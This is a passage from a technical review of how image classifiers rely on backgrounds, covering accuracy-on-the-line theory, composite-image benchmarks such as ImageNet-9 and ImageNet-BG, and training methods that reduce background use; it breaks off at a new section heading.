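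Miller and colleagues explained the line with a simple case. Each image is a list of d numbers with mean μ for one class and −μ for the other, and standard deviation σ around the mean. A linear classifier with weights θ is then right with probability Φ(θ · μ / (σ‖θ‖)). In the new images, the mean becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

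Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + β(θ · Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope α / γ. The second moves a classifier off the line by an amount that depends on how far its weights point in the direction Δ. If Δ is random and d is large, Δ is almost perpendicular to the weights of any classifier trained independently of Δ. The second term is then close to zero, and these classifiers all lie close to the line.

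This may not hold when backgrounds change. If the new images have different backgrounds and the classifier has learned to use the background, Δ points in a direction the classifier uses. The second term then measures the classifier's weight on the background and doesn't vanish as d grows. Two classifiers that are equally accurate on the old images but put different weights on the background will differ in accuracy on the new ones. Miller and colleagues note a similar failure when an adversary who knows the models chooses Δ.

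They also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images in which the new images come from a different hospital, models with 95% accuracy on familiar images scored from about 50% to 95% on new ones. In iWildCam, a dataset of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, the new images come from cameras at other locations, with different backgrounds, angles and lighting. Models pretrained on ImageNet showed a different linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new images than models trained only on the wildlife photographs.

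Where a line exists, researchers can ask whether a model does better than its accuracy predicts. They call the difference effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy predicted by the line

For Li's 14 classifiers, we can use accuracy over all combinations to predict accuracy on the hardest pairing. The best-fitting straight line in log-odds has a slope of about 1.26. XCiT-S24 scores 3.5 points above the line and VGG-16 scores 4.6 below it. Comparing classifiers by their distance from this line is fairer than comparing their raw drops, because it accounts for each classifier's starting accuracy. Wang and colleagues used the same idea to check whether their conclusions about CLIP still held after correcting for accuracy.

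Effective robustness does not measure the background use that the classifiers on the line have in common. If every classifier had b = 0.6, all of them would lie exactly on a line with slope 1 in log-odds and have an effective robustness of zero, but they would still depend on the background. A slope above 1, as in Li's data, means that the hard backgrounds shift stronger classifiers less, but effective robustness leaves this out because it is part of the line. We can therefore use effective robustness to identify classifiers that use backgrounds unusually little for their accuracy, but not to decide between the first two views.

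### Test sets that leave the misleading cue in place

Accuracy on the line seems to suggest that relying on misleading cues does little harm. If it did much harm, some models with high accuracy on familiar images should do badly on unfamiliar ones. But ordinary training, which only minimizes errors on the training images, often does best on both.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the test sets are at fault. A test set can measure the harm from a misleading cue only if it changes how the cue relates to the label in a way that hurts models that use the cue. If the new photographs still mostly show cows on grass, a model that recognizes grass will do well on them too. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a test set reliably reveals reliance on such cues, and conclude that a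 strong positive line should not appear when these conditions hold. The later conference version reports an audit of leading test sets, most of which still show the line.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* quotes Salaudeen disputing the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees that a model will be accurate in use. This assumption resembles the optimistic interpretation of the trends with scale.

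The criticism applies well to ImageNet-V2. That dataset was meant to reproduce ImageNet, so its objects presumably appear in much the same scenes, and the nearly perfect linear relationship between accuracy on the two datasets is weak evidence about backgrounds. The criticism applies less directly to MIXED-RAND and MIXED-NEXT, where the background no longer helps identify the object, yet accuracy on both still rose with ImageNet accuracy.

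The two-number model shows how this can happen. Suppose a misleading background subtracts as much evidence as a matching one adds, so that the log-odds are f + b with a matching background and f − b with a misleading one. Across a group of classifiers,

covariance(f + b, f − b) = variance(f) − variance(b)

The two results therefore rise together whenever classifiers differ more in how well they recognize objects than in how much they use backgrounds. Among Xiao and colleagues' five ImageNet-trained networks, the standard deviation is about 0.36 for f but only about 0.09 for b. So we should expect a rising trend even on misleading backgrounds, although all five networks use the background.

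A rising trend is thus compatible with heavy use of backgrounds, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues warn. But in this simple model, it doesn't prove that the test set left the cue in place, since it may only mean that the classifiers use the cue to a similar degree. Accuracy alone on such a test set is a poor way to rank classifiers by background use, but the gap between their results on matching and misleading backgrounds still measures how much they use the cue.

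Li's results show a third possibility. Li found that the link between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the hardest pairing did not weaken, although it would have if a misleading cue had reversed the order of classifiers. This makes sense if b is larger in weaker classifiers, because hard backgrounds would then lower their accuracy more. However, the hardest pairing does not cleanly reverse what the classifiers had learned, since it includes the fairly common combination of airplanes and buildings.

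The opposite result is possible in theory. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data together with irrelevant features can make accuracy on familiar images negatively correlated with accuracy on unfamiliar ones. They prove a lower bound on the error for linear classifiers under such conditions.

Averages over a whole test set can also hide such failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method called OODSelect to search widely used test sets for groups of similar images on which accuracy on the line does not hold. They found such groups in test sets that show a strong line overall. The search could pick out images that happen to be hard for a few models, but according to Li, the pattern persists in models that the search did not use.

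A smaller BG-Gap could hide similar exceptions. A network might rely less on the background for most insects but still depend on it for those that look much like the leaves around them, and the average would mainly reflect the easier cases. Comparing log-odds corrects for a network's overall accuracy but doesn't show which images it still uses the background to classify.

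## How much of the loss comes from pasting and not from the new background

Log-odds correct for a network's overall accuracy, but not for flaws in the images. A pasted insect may have a jagged outline, a missing leg or an odd size for its new scene. If more accurate networks are less affected by such flaws, they will lose less accuracy on composites even if they rely on backgrounds as much as other networks do.

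### Splitting the loss on ImageNet-9

The full loss in accuracy from ORIGINAL to MIXED-RAND is the BG-Gap plus the loss from pasting, which is accuracy on ORIGINAL minus accuracy on MIXED-SAME. The table splits the full loss into these two parts for eight of the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested.

| Network | Training data | Full loss (points) | Pasting cost (points) | BG-Gap (points) | Pasting share of full loss (%) |
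|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | ImageNet | 34.9 | 21.3 | 13.6 | 61 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | ImageNet | 27.8 | 15.9 | 11.9 | 57 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 19.9 | 13.9 | 6.0 | 70 |
| WRN-50x2 | ImageNet | 22.8 | 14.1 | 8.7 | 62 |
| DPN-92 | ImageNet | 19.2 | 11.4 | 7.8 | 59 |
| AlexNet | IN-9L | 32.5 | 10.5 | 22.0 | 32 |
| ResNet-50 | IN-9L | 20.7 | 6.4 | 14.3 | 31 |
| VGG16-BN | IN-9L | 19.6 | 6.6 | 13.0 | 34 |

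For the networks trained on ImageNet, pasting accounts for about three fifths or more of the loss. If a paper reports only the drop from original to swapped images for such networks, most of that drop is unrelated to whether the new background fits the object's class. The full loss also exaggerates how much background reliance has fallen. It is 15.7 points smaller for DPN-92 than for MobileNet-v3, but 9.9 of those points come from a smaller loss from pasting.

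The two ResNet-50 networks have almost the same full loss, 19.9 and 20.7 points, but the one trained on ImageNet loses more than twice as much to pasting, while the one trained on IN-9L has more than twice the BG-Gap. The ImageNet network may lose more to pasting because a strange outline can push it towards a class outside the nine groups, an error that the IN-9L network cannot make.

It is less clear that more accurate networks handle pasting better. Moving an object to a same-class background lowers the log-odds of a correct classification by 1.48 for MobileNet-v3 and 1.64 for DPN-92, a difference within sampling error. DPN-92 loses fewer percentage points of accuracy mainly because it starts higher, at 96.8% on ORIGINAL compared with 91.0% for MobileNet-v3.

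Pasting can also inflate the BG-Gap, because it lowers accuracy on both mixed sets to a level where the same background evidence changes more answers. If we instead subtracted each network's log-odds difference between the mixed sets from its log-odds on the untouched photographs, MobileNet-v3 would lose 6.1 percentage points rather than 13.6, and DPN-92 would lose 2.1 rather than 7.8. This assumes that object and background evidence add up, and that the background has as much influence in a photograph as in a composite. If both assumptions hold, MIXED-SAME is a good control on the log-odds scale but not in percentage points.

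### What else MIXED-SAME changes

Some of the accuracy lost on MIXED-SAME is a background effect, not damage from cutting and pasting. MIXED-SAME replaces the object's own scene with one from the same broad class, and ImageNet-9's "bird" covers 52 narrower classes, so a flamingo may be pasted into a forest from a toucan photo. The BG-Gap leaves out this part of the background effect.

A smaller error works in the opposite direction, because the tiled patch in a new background gives a clue to the original object's size. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images of objects against black backgrounds, and it still classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly, roughly twice the chance rate. The size clue fits the pasted object's class in MIXED-SAME but usually not in MIXED-RAND, so part of the BG-Gap may reflect object size rather than scenery.

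Xiao and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on MIXED-SAME and another on ORIGINAL, and the two scored 74.4% and 73.8% on MIXED-SAME composites. The first network lost only 0.6 points between ORIGINAL and MIXED-SAME, compared with 12.2 for the second, because it did worse on the original photographs. If unfamiliar edges caused most of the loss from pasting, training on composites should have raised accuracy on them by much more. Composites may contain less information, because parts of the object are missing and its own scene is gone. Poor training images could also explain the result, since the team removed bad cut-outs by hand only from the test set.

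### Thirteen models on ImageNet-BG

Piekarek and Szyc (2025) checked the quality of the objects more systematically in a newer benchmark, *ImageNet-BG*. They took objects from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects, and put them on new backgrounds, including scene photographs from SUN397, textures, plain white, plain black and random noise. The dataset has 434,121 images, including the unaltered ones. Human annotators gave the cut-outs in each class an overall rating from "bad" to "very good", considering their detail, cropping, size and distinctiveness.

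The table gives results for seven of the 13 models. "Abstract" backgrounds are those without a scene, such as white or noise.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Drop on abstract backgrounds (points) | Drop on real backgrounds (points) | Drop on real backgrounds, top-rated classes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 58.1 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 22.4 |
| MobileNet V3 | 75.8 | 14.9 | 24.3 | 19.0 |
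| VGG 19 | 76.3 | 11.2 | 16.1 | 11.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6 | 11.1 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| ViT-L | 81.8 | 11.4 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| MaxViT-T | 84.5 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 6.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 4.9 |

ConvNeXt-L was the most robust model. Piekarek and Szyc report that it declined by 6.4% on real backgrounds, which matches its average decline over the classes rated good or very good. Over all classes, the drop was 9.5 points.

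More accurate models tended to lose less accuracy. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between accuracy on unaltered images and the drop on real backgrounds is −0.89 when the drop is measured in percentage points and about −0.74 when it is measured in log-odds. But ViT-L lost 3.8 points more than ResNet-152 despite being slightly more accurate, and MobileNet V3 lost 8 points more than VGG 19 at nearly the same accuracy.

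These drops have the same problem as the full loss on ImageNet-9, because the benchmark has no backgrounds of the object's own class. The abstract backgrounds help a little because they contain no misleading scene. For every model, more than half of the drop already occurred on them. Going from abstract to real backgrounds lowered accuracy by a further 3 to 9 points. This additional loss is more weakly related to model accuracy, with a rank correlation of about −0.5, so much of the trend in ImageNet-BG comes from how well models handle an isolated object.

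An abstract background can affect predictions too. *ImageNet-E* (2023) reports that background changes lowered accuracy by 13.3%, and busy patterns such as leopard print lowered it by as much as 35.5%. One model classified a goldfish on a pattern of Chinese trigrams as a dishwasher, perhaps because the pattern looked like stacked plates.

Counting only the classes whose cut-outs people rated highest reduced the drop by 4 to 6 points for 12 of the 13 models, and by 3 points for AlexNet. Poor cut-outs therefore raised the drops of weak and strong models by similar amounts, so they cannot make the drop vary with accuracy. They did hide some of the relative difference between models, since AlexNet lost 2.7 times as much as ConvNeXt-L on all classes but 4.6 times as much on the top-rated ones.

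Averages also hide differences between classes. Accuracy on neck braces fell from 73.7% to 0.4% on real backgrounds, probably because the cut-out left out the person wearing the brace, while accuracy on pomegranates rose from 65.4% to 77.8%. For leaf beetles, a top-rated class, a selection of models scored 85.2% on the photographs, 64.4% on abstract backgrounds and 52.2% on real ones. Almost two thirds of that loss was therefore already present on abstract backgrounds, which don't place the beetle in a wrong scene.

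### Small and off-centre objects

Photographers tend to center their subject and let it fill much of the frame, so a composite that shrinks or moves the object differs from ImageNet in another way. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) varied the object's size and position together with the background to see how the three interact.

They removed the objects from ImageNet images and filled the holes by inpainting. They then pasted each object at one of three sizes, covering a quarter, about a seventh or a sixteenth of the picture. Each object went in the centre or the top right corner, on either its own inpainted background or a random one. The own-background version is a stricter control than MIXED-SAME in one respect, because the object keeps its own scene. The table shows results for objects in the centre, with gaps calculated before rounding.

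| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Quarter of image: own background (%) | Random background (%) | Gap (points) | Sixteenth of image: own background (%) | Random background (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.2 | 72.4 | 55.9 | 16.6 | 45.8 | 11.8 | 34.0 |
| CoAtNet | 83.6 | 72.7 | 45.5 | 27.3 | 40.8 | 5.3 | 35.5 |
| MViTv2 | 83.8 | 70.5 | 48.0 | 22.5 | 41.4 | 5.4 | 36.0 |
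| Hiera | 84.5 | 74.1 | 47.3 | 26.8 | 49.5 | 4.6 | 44.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 85.9 | 79.8 | 67.4 | 12.4 | 59.6 | 20.2 | 39.5 |

Shrinking an object on its own background lowered accuracy even though the scene had not changed. At the smallest size, accuracy was 26 to 43 points below ImageNet accuracy. Anyone who compared untouched photographs with small objects on random backgrounds would wrongly attribute this entire drop to the background.

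The background also mattered more when the object was small. The gap grew by 8 to 27 points between the largest and smallest sizes. Percentage points understate this, because accuracy on random backgrounds was close to zero for some models and could hardly fall further. In log-odds, the gap grew at each step down in size for all five models, from 0.6–1.2 at the largest size to 1.8–3.0 at the smallest. This may be because a smaller object gives the model less information and leaves more of the background visible.

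The object's position mattered less than its size. At the largest size, moving the object from the centre to the corner increased the gap for four of the five models, by up to 5 points, and reduced it slightly for ResNet-50. Moving the object had a far larger effect in a second version of the dataset. For that version, Fatima and colleagues chose backgrounds that were easy to classify without their object, such as bobsled runs, and objects, nearly all dogs, that models recognized mostly without relying on the background. There, the gap for ConvNeXt-Base was 37.8 points with the object in the centre and 62.8 with it in the corner.

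The gap does not follow ImageNet accuracy in this small group. ConvNeXt-Base is the most accurate and has the smallest gap for large objects, but ResNet-50 is the least accurate and has the second smallest. Another ResNet-50, with an ImageNet accuracy of 80.3%, had a gap of 27.8 points for large central objects. The two ResNet-50s have nearly the same accuracy, but their gaps differ by 11 points.

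Even this ordering depends on how the objects were cut out. The main results use whole bounding boxes, so some of the original background is pasted along with each object. When Fatima and colleagues used outlines from a segmentation model instead, the gaps for large central objects ranged only from 23.9 to 27.6 points. ConvNeXt-Base no longer had the smallest gap, as its gap had doubled from 12.4 to 24.9. Perhaps the original background inside the box had helped it. But the outlines often miss parts of thin objects such as insects, so Fatima and colleagues preferred the boxes.

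### Composites and natural photographs

Photographs of objects in unusual places have no cut edges. *ImageNet-D* (2024) criticizes ImageNet-9's cut-and-paste images as unrealistic, but notes that collecting real photographs under controlled conditions takes a lot of time and labour. It gives the example of ObjectNet, for which workers photographed objects in chosen settings. These photographs have natural light, shadows and proportions, so a fall in accuracy on them resembles the fall a user would see.

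Other things change along with the scene. Xiao and colleagues point out that ObjectNet combines unusual backgrounds with unfamiliar orientations, so a chair on a bed may also be lying on its side. When Rubinstein and colleagues masked the background in CounterAnimal, more than half of CLIP's drop in accuracy remained. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) found that objects in 15 ImageNet classes with strong misleading cues were smaller and less centred than those in a comparison set. We can't tell from such photographs alone whether a model fails because of the surroundings or because the object is hard to see.

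Framing may matter a great deal for natural images. *ImageNet-Hard* reports that six well-known networks could correctly classify 98.91% of ImageNet images with suitable zooming and cropping, so some apparent failures on unusual scenes may disappear if the camera moves closer. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) adds sixteen human annotations to ImageNet images to help explain mistakes due to factors such as pose, lighting and background. Researchers could use these to compare photographs that differ in background but not in pose.

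A composite keeps the object's pixels the same, so pose and lighting on the object cannot explain a difference between two backgrounds. But we can't tell from it how much of the loss in accuracy comes from the picture looking implausible. *ObjectCompose* (2024) keeps the object's boundaries and has an image generator draw a new scene around it, which should leave fewer visible seams than pasting. However, the generator may add cues that the researcher did not ask for.

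### Controls for comparing models

A fair comparison needs at least three accuracies for each model: on the original photograph, on the object cut out and pasted onto a matching background, and on the object cut out and pasted the same way onto a random background. Readers can then calculate the accuracy lost to pasting and the effect of the background on any scale. A fourth accuracy, with the object pasted onto its own inpainted background, is also useful, because comparing it with the accuracy on another scene of the same class shows how much the model relied on the particular scene. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) built a system that can produce all of these backgrounds, blurs the object's edge slightly, and sets size and position separately. However, it selects cut-outs partly so that the leftover background gives classifiers little evidence of the object's class, so its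 composites may understate how much ordinary scenes help.

Pasting an object back into its own scene, as Li did, is also a good check on the editing. It catches damage from blending but not an object lit from the wrong side in a new scene, since the light still matches in the original one. Measuring visible seams directly covers part of this gap, and in ImageNet-OOC1k it made almost no difference to the results.

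Researchers should keep the object's size and position the same in every condition and report results separately for small and large objects. They should also choose the image resolution carefully. Li showed every classifier the same images at 224 by 224 pixels, which keeps the test identical but may put networks designed for larger images at a disadvantage. Researchers should choose the backgrounds before they look at any model's errors. In *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, Liao and Chen (2025) select backgrounds by how closely they relate to the object in meaning, so a test can include both plausible and implausible scenes.

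## Experiments that separate weaker background use from stronger object recognition

Even with good controls, the BG-Gap can shrink because the background evidence b gets smaller or because the object evidence f gets larger. The two changes affect other measurements differently, so several tests of the same network can help tell them apart.

| Measurement | If background use weakens | If object recognition strengthens |
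|---|---|---|
| Background-only accuracy | falls towards chance | holds or rises |
| Object-only accuracy | holds | rises |
| Accuracy on MIXED-SAME | falls towards accuracy on MIXED-RAND | rises |
| Accuracy on MIXED-RAND | holds or rises | rises |
| BG-Gap in points | shrinks | shrinks, if accuracy is well above 50% |
| BG-Gap in log-odds | shrinks | holds |

### A network that drops the background

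Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on MIXED-RAND, where the background carries no information about the label. Its results show what weaker background use looks like in practice. They also trained networks on the other versions of ImageNet-9 and tested each network on all the versions. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of these networks. IN-9L has about four times as many photographs as ORIGINAL.

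| Trained on | ORIGINAL | MIXED-SAME | MIXED-RAND | MIXED-NEXT | Object-only | Background-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORIGINAL | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 63.2 | 40.5 |
| IN-9L | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 71.2 | 84.1 | 43.6 |
| MIXED-SAME | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 61.7 | 41.6 |
| MIXED-RAND | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 14.6 |
| MIXED-NEXT | 52.3 | 48.5 | 53.3 | 78.1 | 59.6 | 8.2 |
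| ONLY-FG | 54.6 | 47.6 | 35.9 | 33.0 | 84.2 | 22.6 |

The network trained on MIXED-RAND classifies 14.6% of background-only images correctly, compared with 11.1% for guessing. A matching background doesn't help it, since it scores 71.3% on MIXED-SAME and 71.5% on MIXED-RAND. Across the five versions that contain the right object, its accuracy varies by at most 3.8 points. It beats the network trained on ORIGINAL by 22.3 points on MIXED-NEXT. Xiao and colleagues report a 17.3-point advantage on MIXED-RAND, but the accuracies in their full table differ by 18.0 points.

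The network trained on MIXED-RAND also recognizes objects better than the one trained on ORIGINAL. Its object-only accuracy is 11.7 points higher, so the two explanations can both be true. Training on cut-out objects can't explain the improvement, because the network trained on MIXED-SAME also had such training and scored slightly lower than the ORIGINAL network on object-only and MIXED-RAND images. Random backgrounds seem to have made the MIXED-RAND network learn more from the objects.

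Training on images with random backgrounds lowers accuracy on ORIGINAL photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%, but most of this loss comes with training on composites of any kind. The network trained on MIXED-SAME, where the backgrounds still fit the objects, reaches only 75.0%, which accounts for 10.9 of the 12.7 points lost. Making the backgrounds random lowers accuracy by a further 1.8 points. That last figure is uncertain because it compares only one network per training set, but it is much smaller than the total loss.

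The IN-9L network shows nearly the opposite pattern. Its object-only accuracy is 20.9 points higher than that of the network trained on ORIGINAL, and its background-only accuracy is 3.1 points higher. The BG-Gap shrinks from 20.2 points to 14.3, but the benefit of a matching background in log-odds grows from 0.89 to 1.06, a difference of about two standard errors. In this pair of networks, the BG-Gap shrank because object recognition improved, while background use stayed the same or increased slightly.

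The IN-9L network also benefits more from an object's outline, which is further evidence that it recognizes objects better. The outline is visible in NO-FG but not in ONLY-BG-B. The network trained on ORIGINAL scores 9.3 points higher on NO-FG than on ONLY-BG-B, while the IN-9L network scores 21.8 points higher.

The last two rows of the table show why no single measure is enough. The network trained on MIXED-NEXT has learned that each kind of scene goes with one particular wrong class, and its accuracy depends heavily on whether that rule holds. Yet it scores 8.2% on background-only images, below chance, which on its own would suggest that it ignores backgrounds. The network trained on ONLY-FG has the highest object-only accuracy in the table, measured with objects on black, but it gets only 35.9% right on random backgrounds.

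In ordinary networks trained on ImageNet, background-only accuracy tends to rise with ImageNet accuracy, unlike the MIXED-RAND pattern. Xiao and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Networks may need background signals to reach their reported accuracies, or their design or training may lead them to use background features even when they could reach the same accuracy without them. Results from the network trained on MIXED-RAND don't show which explanation is right, because that network never reached the accuracy of the best ordinary networks.

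### Sorting images one at a time

Averages also don't show which images' predictions depend on the background. Xiao and colleagues sorted the test images by comparing three predictions for each: on the full photograph, on the object in MIXED-RAND and on the background in ONLY-BG-T. They treated the MIXED-RAND prediction as based on the object alone and the ONLY-BG-T prediction as based on the background alone.

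| Category | Full photograph | Object on random background | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BG Required | right | wrong | right |
| BG+FG Required | right | wrong | wrong |
| BG Fools | wrong | right | wrong |
| BG+FG Fools | wrong | right | right |
| BG Irrelevant | right or wrong | same result as full photograph | either |

For the network trained on ORIGINAL, the two "Required" categories together contain about 35% of the images. "BG Fools" contains about 3%, and the examples Xiao and colleagues show have confusing scenes that could easily belong to another class. So in ordinary photographs, the background helps this network far more often than it hurts.

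Pasting probably accounts for part of the 35%. This network's accuracy falls by 32.4 points from ORIGINAL to MIXED-RAND, and it loses 12.2 of those points even when the new background comes from the object's own class. The "Required" categories also include images that the network misclassified because of the new background, not just those it misclassified because the original background was missing.

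"BG Irrelevant", conversely, can include images whose background affected the prediction. Suppose a leaf raises the probability of "insect" from 0.80 to 0.99. The network gives the right answer with or without the leaf, so the image counts as "BG Irrelevant" even though the leaf contributed. Each image is also tested with only one random background, and another might have put it in a different category.

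Comparing networks by these categories has the same ambiguity as comparing them by BG-Gap. For the IN-9L network, accuracy falls by 20.7 points from ORIGINAL to MIXED-RAND instead of 32.4, so on balance the network needs the background for fewer images. But an image can leave the "Required" group just because the network has become better at recognizing the object.

### Tracking the response as the image appears

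A background may affect a network's answer while the object is hard to see and stop affecting it once the object is clear. Tests on fully revealed images miss this effect. You's method, DECAF (Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility), tests for it by revealing two images gradually and comparing the network's predictions at each stage.

The two images show the same object on different backgrounds, usually one from MIXED-SAME and one from MIXED-RAND. Both start as the same blurred average of the pair and change step by step into the finished composites, over nine stages. Let q be the probability that the network gives to the correct class. At stage t, the response is

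r(t) = q(image with matching background) − q(image with random background)

and d is the response at the last stage, when both images are complete. You then classifies the response at each stage:

- If d is at least 0.02 in size, a response with the same sign as d is evidence, and one with the opposite sign is contradiction.
- If d is smaller than 0.02, any response is fragility.

Averaged over stages and images, the three components add up exactly to the average size of the response. Suppose a classifier's final probability for an insect is 0.90 on a flower and 0.60 on a lawn. If the probability at an earlier stage is 0.15 higher on the flower, that difference counts as evidence, and if it is 0.10 higher on the lawn, the difference counts as contradiction. For another insect, the final probabilities might be 0.95 on the flower and 0.94 on the lawn. A difference of 0.25 while the two images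 were still blurred would then count as fragility, because the background made almost no difference in the end.

You first tested the method on simple computer-generated scenes in which wall colour usually went with an object's shape. Across 52 training checkpoints, evidence for wall colour minus evidence for shape correlated at 0.94 with the accuracy lost when you reversed the link between wall colour and shape, so in these scenes the evidence component measured reliance on a background cue.

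The main test used 72 models. Twenty-four were existing ImageNet classifiers, ranging from ResNets to recent transformers. The other 48 came from fine-tuning six architectures twice on each of four versions of ImageNet-9 (ORIGINAL, MIXED-RAND, MIXED-NEXT and ONLY-FG). The models varied widely in how much they used backgrounds, and some should have learned to ignore them.

You then checked the components against separately measured behaviour in 32 of the models and 768 objects. The evidence score ranked an image that showed background reliance above one that did not 93% of the time, while the plain difference d did so 96% of the time. Following the whole sequence therefore gave no advantage for detecting reliance on finished images. You expected this because reliance is defined here as a change between finished images.

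Fragility contributed more. You's test was to find, among pairs with almost no final difference, the images whose predictions could still change substantially when the background was blurred, made noisy or otherwise disturbed. Fragility ranked these images above the rest 88% of the time, while the size of d did worse than chance. So a background that appears harmless in a clear image can still matter under other conditions. You cautions that fragility doesn't reveal the cause, which could be unnatural intermediate images or a model that is merely uncertain.

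In You's experiments, revealing images patch by patch instead of all at once increased the total response by nearly 80% and more than quadrupled fragility, but barely changed evidence. The ranking of models by evidence also stayed similar, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.77 for the two kinds of background change, compared with 0.17 and 0.26 for the total response. Models therefore differ fairly consistently in how much background evidence they show.

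You does not report whether those differences follow the models' accuracy, so the study doesn't settle whether better classifiers use backgrounds less. Even a clear decline in evidence with accuracy would be hard to interpret, because You measures responses in probabilities. Two classifiers could have the same background evidence, b = 0.6 in log-odds, but different object evidence, f. If f = 1, the final probability is 0.83 with the background and 0.73 without it, and the difference of 0.10 counts as evidence. If f = 4, the probabilities are 0.990 and 0.982, and the difference is below the threshold. Halfway through, if object and background each supplied half their evidence, the second classifier's probabilities would differ by about 0.03, which would count as fragility. Better object recognition alone would therefore move the response from evidence to fragility. The method accepts any numerical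 score, so applying it to log-odds would avoid most of this problem.

### Training networks to use backgrounds less

Training methods that target backgrounds provide another test. If they reduce background use while barely changing ordinary accuracy, the two are not tightly linked. One method from 2026 changes the images, and another changes the loss.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* builds on the same idea as MIXED-RAND but needs few hand-made outlines. For Waterbirds, one person marked the patches containing the bird in 287 photographs, which took a little over four hours. A small network learned from these to find the birds in the rest of the training set, and a second network filled in the holes left by the birds. The method then resized, rotated and moved the birds, pasted them onto randomly chosen backgrounds, and trained the classifier on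 the resulting images.

In the standard Waterbirds training set, 95% of the birds appear on a matching background. The table compares a ResNet-50 trained ordinarily with one trained using background swapping, both on this set and on a version with no mismatched birds.

| Training set | Method | Accuracy on worst combination (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some mismatched birds | ordinary | 74.9 | 93.6 |
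| Some mismatched birds | swapping | 93.0 | 95.0 |
| No mismatched birds | ordinary | 33.4 | 68.4 |
| No mismatched birds | swapping | 92.2 | 95.1 |

Swapping backgrounds removed most of the harm even when the original photographs included no birds on mismatched backgrounds. A vision transformer improved similarly. Overall accuracy also rose, but the test images include mismatched backgrounds, so this doesn't measure accuracy on familiar objects in familiar scenes alone. Accuracy on matching backgrounds could have fallen, though not by very much, because even the worst combination of bird and background is above 92%. Accuracy on the worst combination fell sharply when the labels left out patches that the bird only partly covered, so outlines matter a good deal. The paper doesn't test swapping on ImageNet, where cutting out a thousand kinds of object would be harder.

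Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, leave the training images alone. In a network such as ResNet-50, the score for each class is a sum of contributions from positions on a grid. Let c be how much one position favours the correct class over a rival. Ordinary training reduces

loss = log [1 + Σ exp(−sum of c over all positions)]

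where Σ runs over the rival classes. Support for the correct class lowers this loss wherever it comes from. Setpal and Liu change what happens at background positions:

loss = log [1 + Σ exp(−sum of c over object positions + sum of |c| over background positions)]

Any contribution from the background raises the new loss, even one that favours the correct class. Suppose there is one rival class, the object contributes 2 and a single background position contributes 1. Removing the background's contribution would raise the ordinary loss from 0.05 to 0.13 but lower the new loss from 0.31 to 0.13. Training with the new loss therefore pushes the network towards removing that contribution. The method requires a rough mask of the object only during training.

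Setpal and Liu fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks with this loss and tested them on ImageNet-BG and on a version of Waterbirds whose training set has no birds on mismatched backgrounds. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training first and the new loss second. The background share is the fraction of the total contribution, ignoring sign, that comes from background positions in the test images.

| Test | Grid | Accuracy, usual backgrounds (%) | Accuracy, changed backgrounds (%) | Background share (%) |
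|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 7 × 7 | 82.9 → 81.9 | 74.8 → 75.8 | 31.8 → 14.9 |
| ImageNet | 14 × 14 | 82.3 → 81.3 | 74.7 → 76.8 | 28.3 → 9.3 |
| Waterbirds | 7 × 7 | 98.7 → 94.4 | 41.7 → 73.3 | 46.1 → 12.9 |
| Waterbirds | 14 × 14 | 98.5 → 94.4 | 38.4 → 79.1 | 58.8 → 9.5 |

On ImageNet, the background share fell by half or more, while ordinary accuracy fell by about one point. On the finer grid, the loss from changed backgrounds shrank from 7.6 points to 4.4, and by about 40% in log-odds. Better object recognition can't explain this, because accuracy on the usual backgrounds went down. Two networks whose ImageNet accuracy differs by one point can therefore differ considerably in how much they use the background.

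The fall in the background share probably exaggerates the drop in background use, though. Deep features at an object's position also carry information from its surroundings, so a network could lower the new loss partly by passing background information through object positions, where the loss doesn't penalize it. This may be one reason why accuracy on changed backgrounds rose by only 1 to 2 points despite the large fall in the share. Damage from cutting and pasting may also have limited the gain, since it remains in those images however the network uses the background.

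On Waterbirds, the loss and the gain were both larger, with accuracy falling 4 points on matching backgrounds and rising 32 to 41 points on mismatched ones, because the background had predicted the label perfectly during training. Setpal and Liu also tried blacking out the background in every training image. On ImageNet with the coarser grid, this gave 80.2% accuracy on the usual backgrounds and 72.9% on changed ones, both lower than with ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues' network trained on ONLY-FG had failed in a similar way because it had never had to pick an object out of a scene.

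## Which parts of training change background reliance

Some training methods are designed to reduce background reliance, by swapping backgrounds or penalizing their contribution. Some ordinary training choices also seem to change it, though they aren't meant to. The most useful comparisons are between networks that differ in only one of these choices.

### One architecture, two training sets

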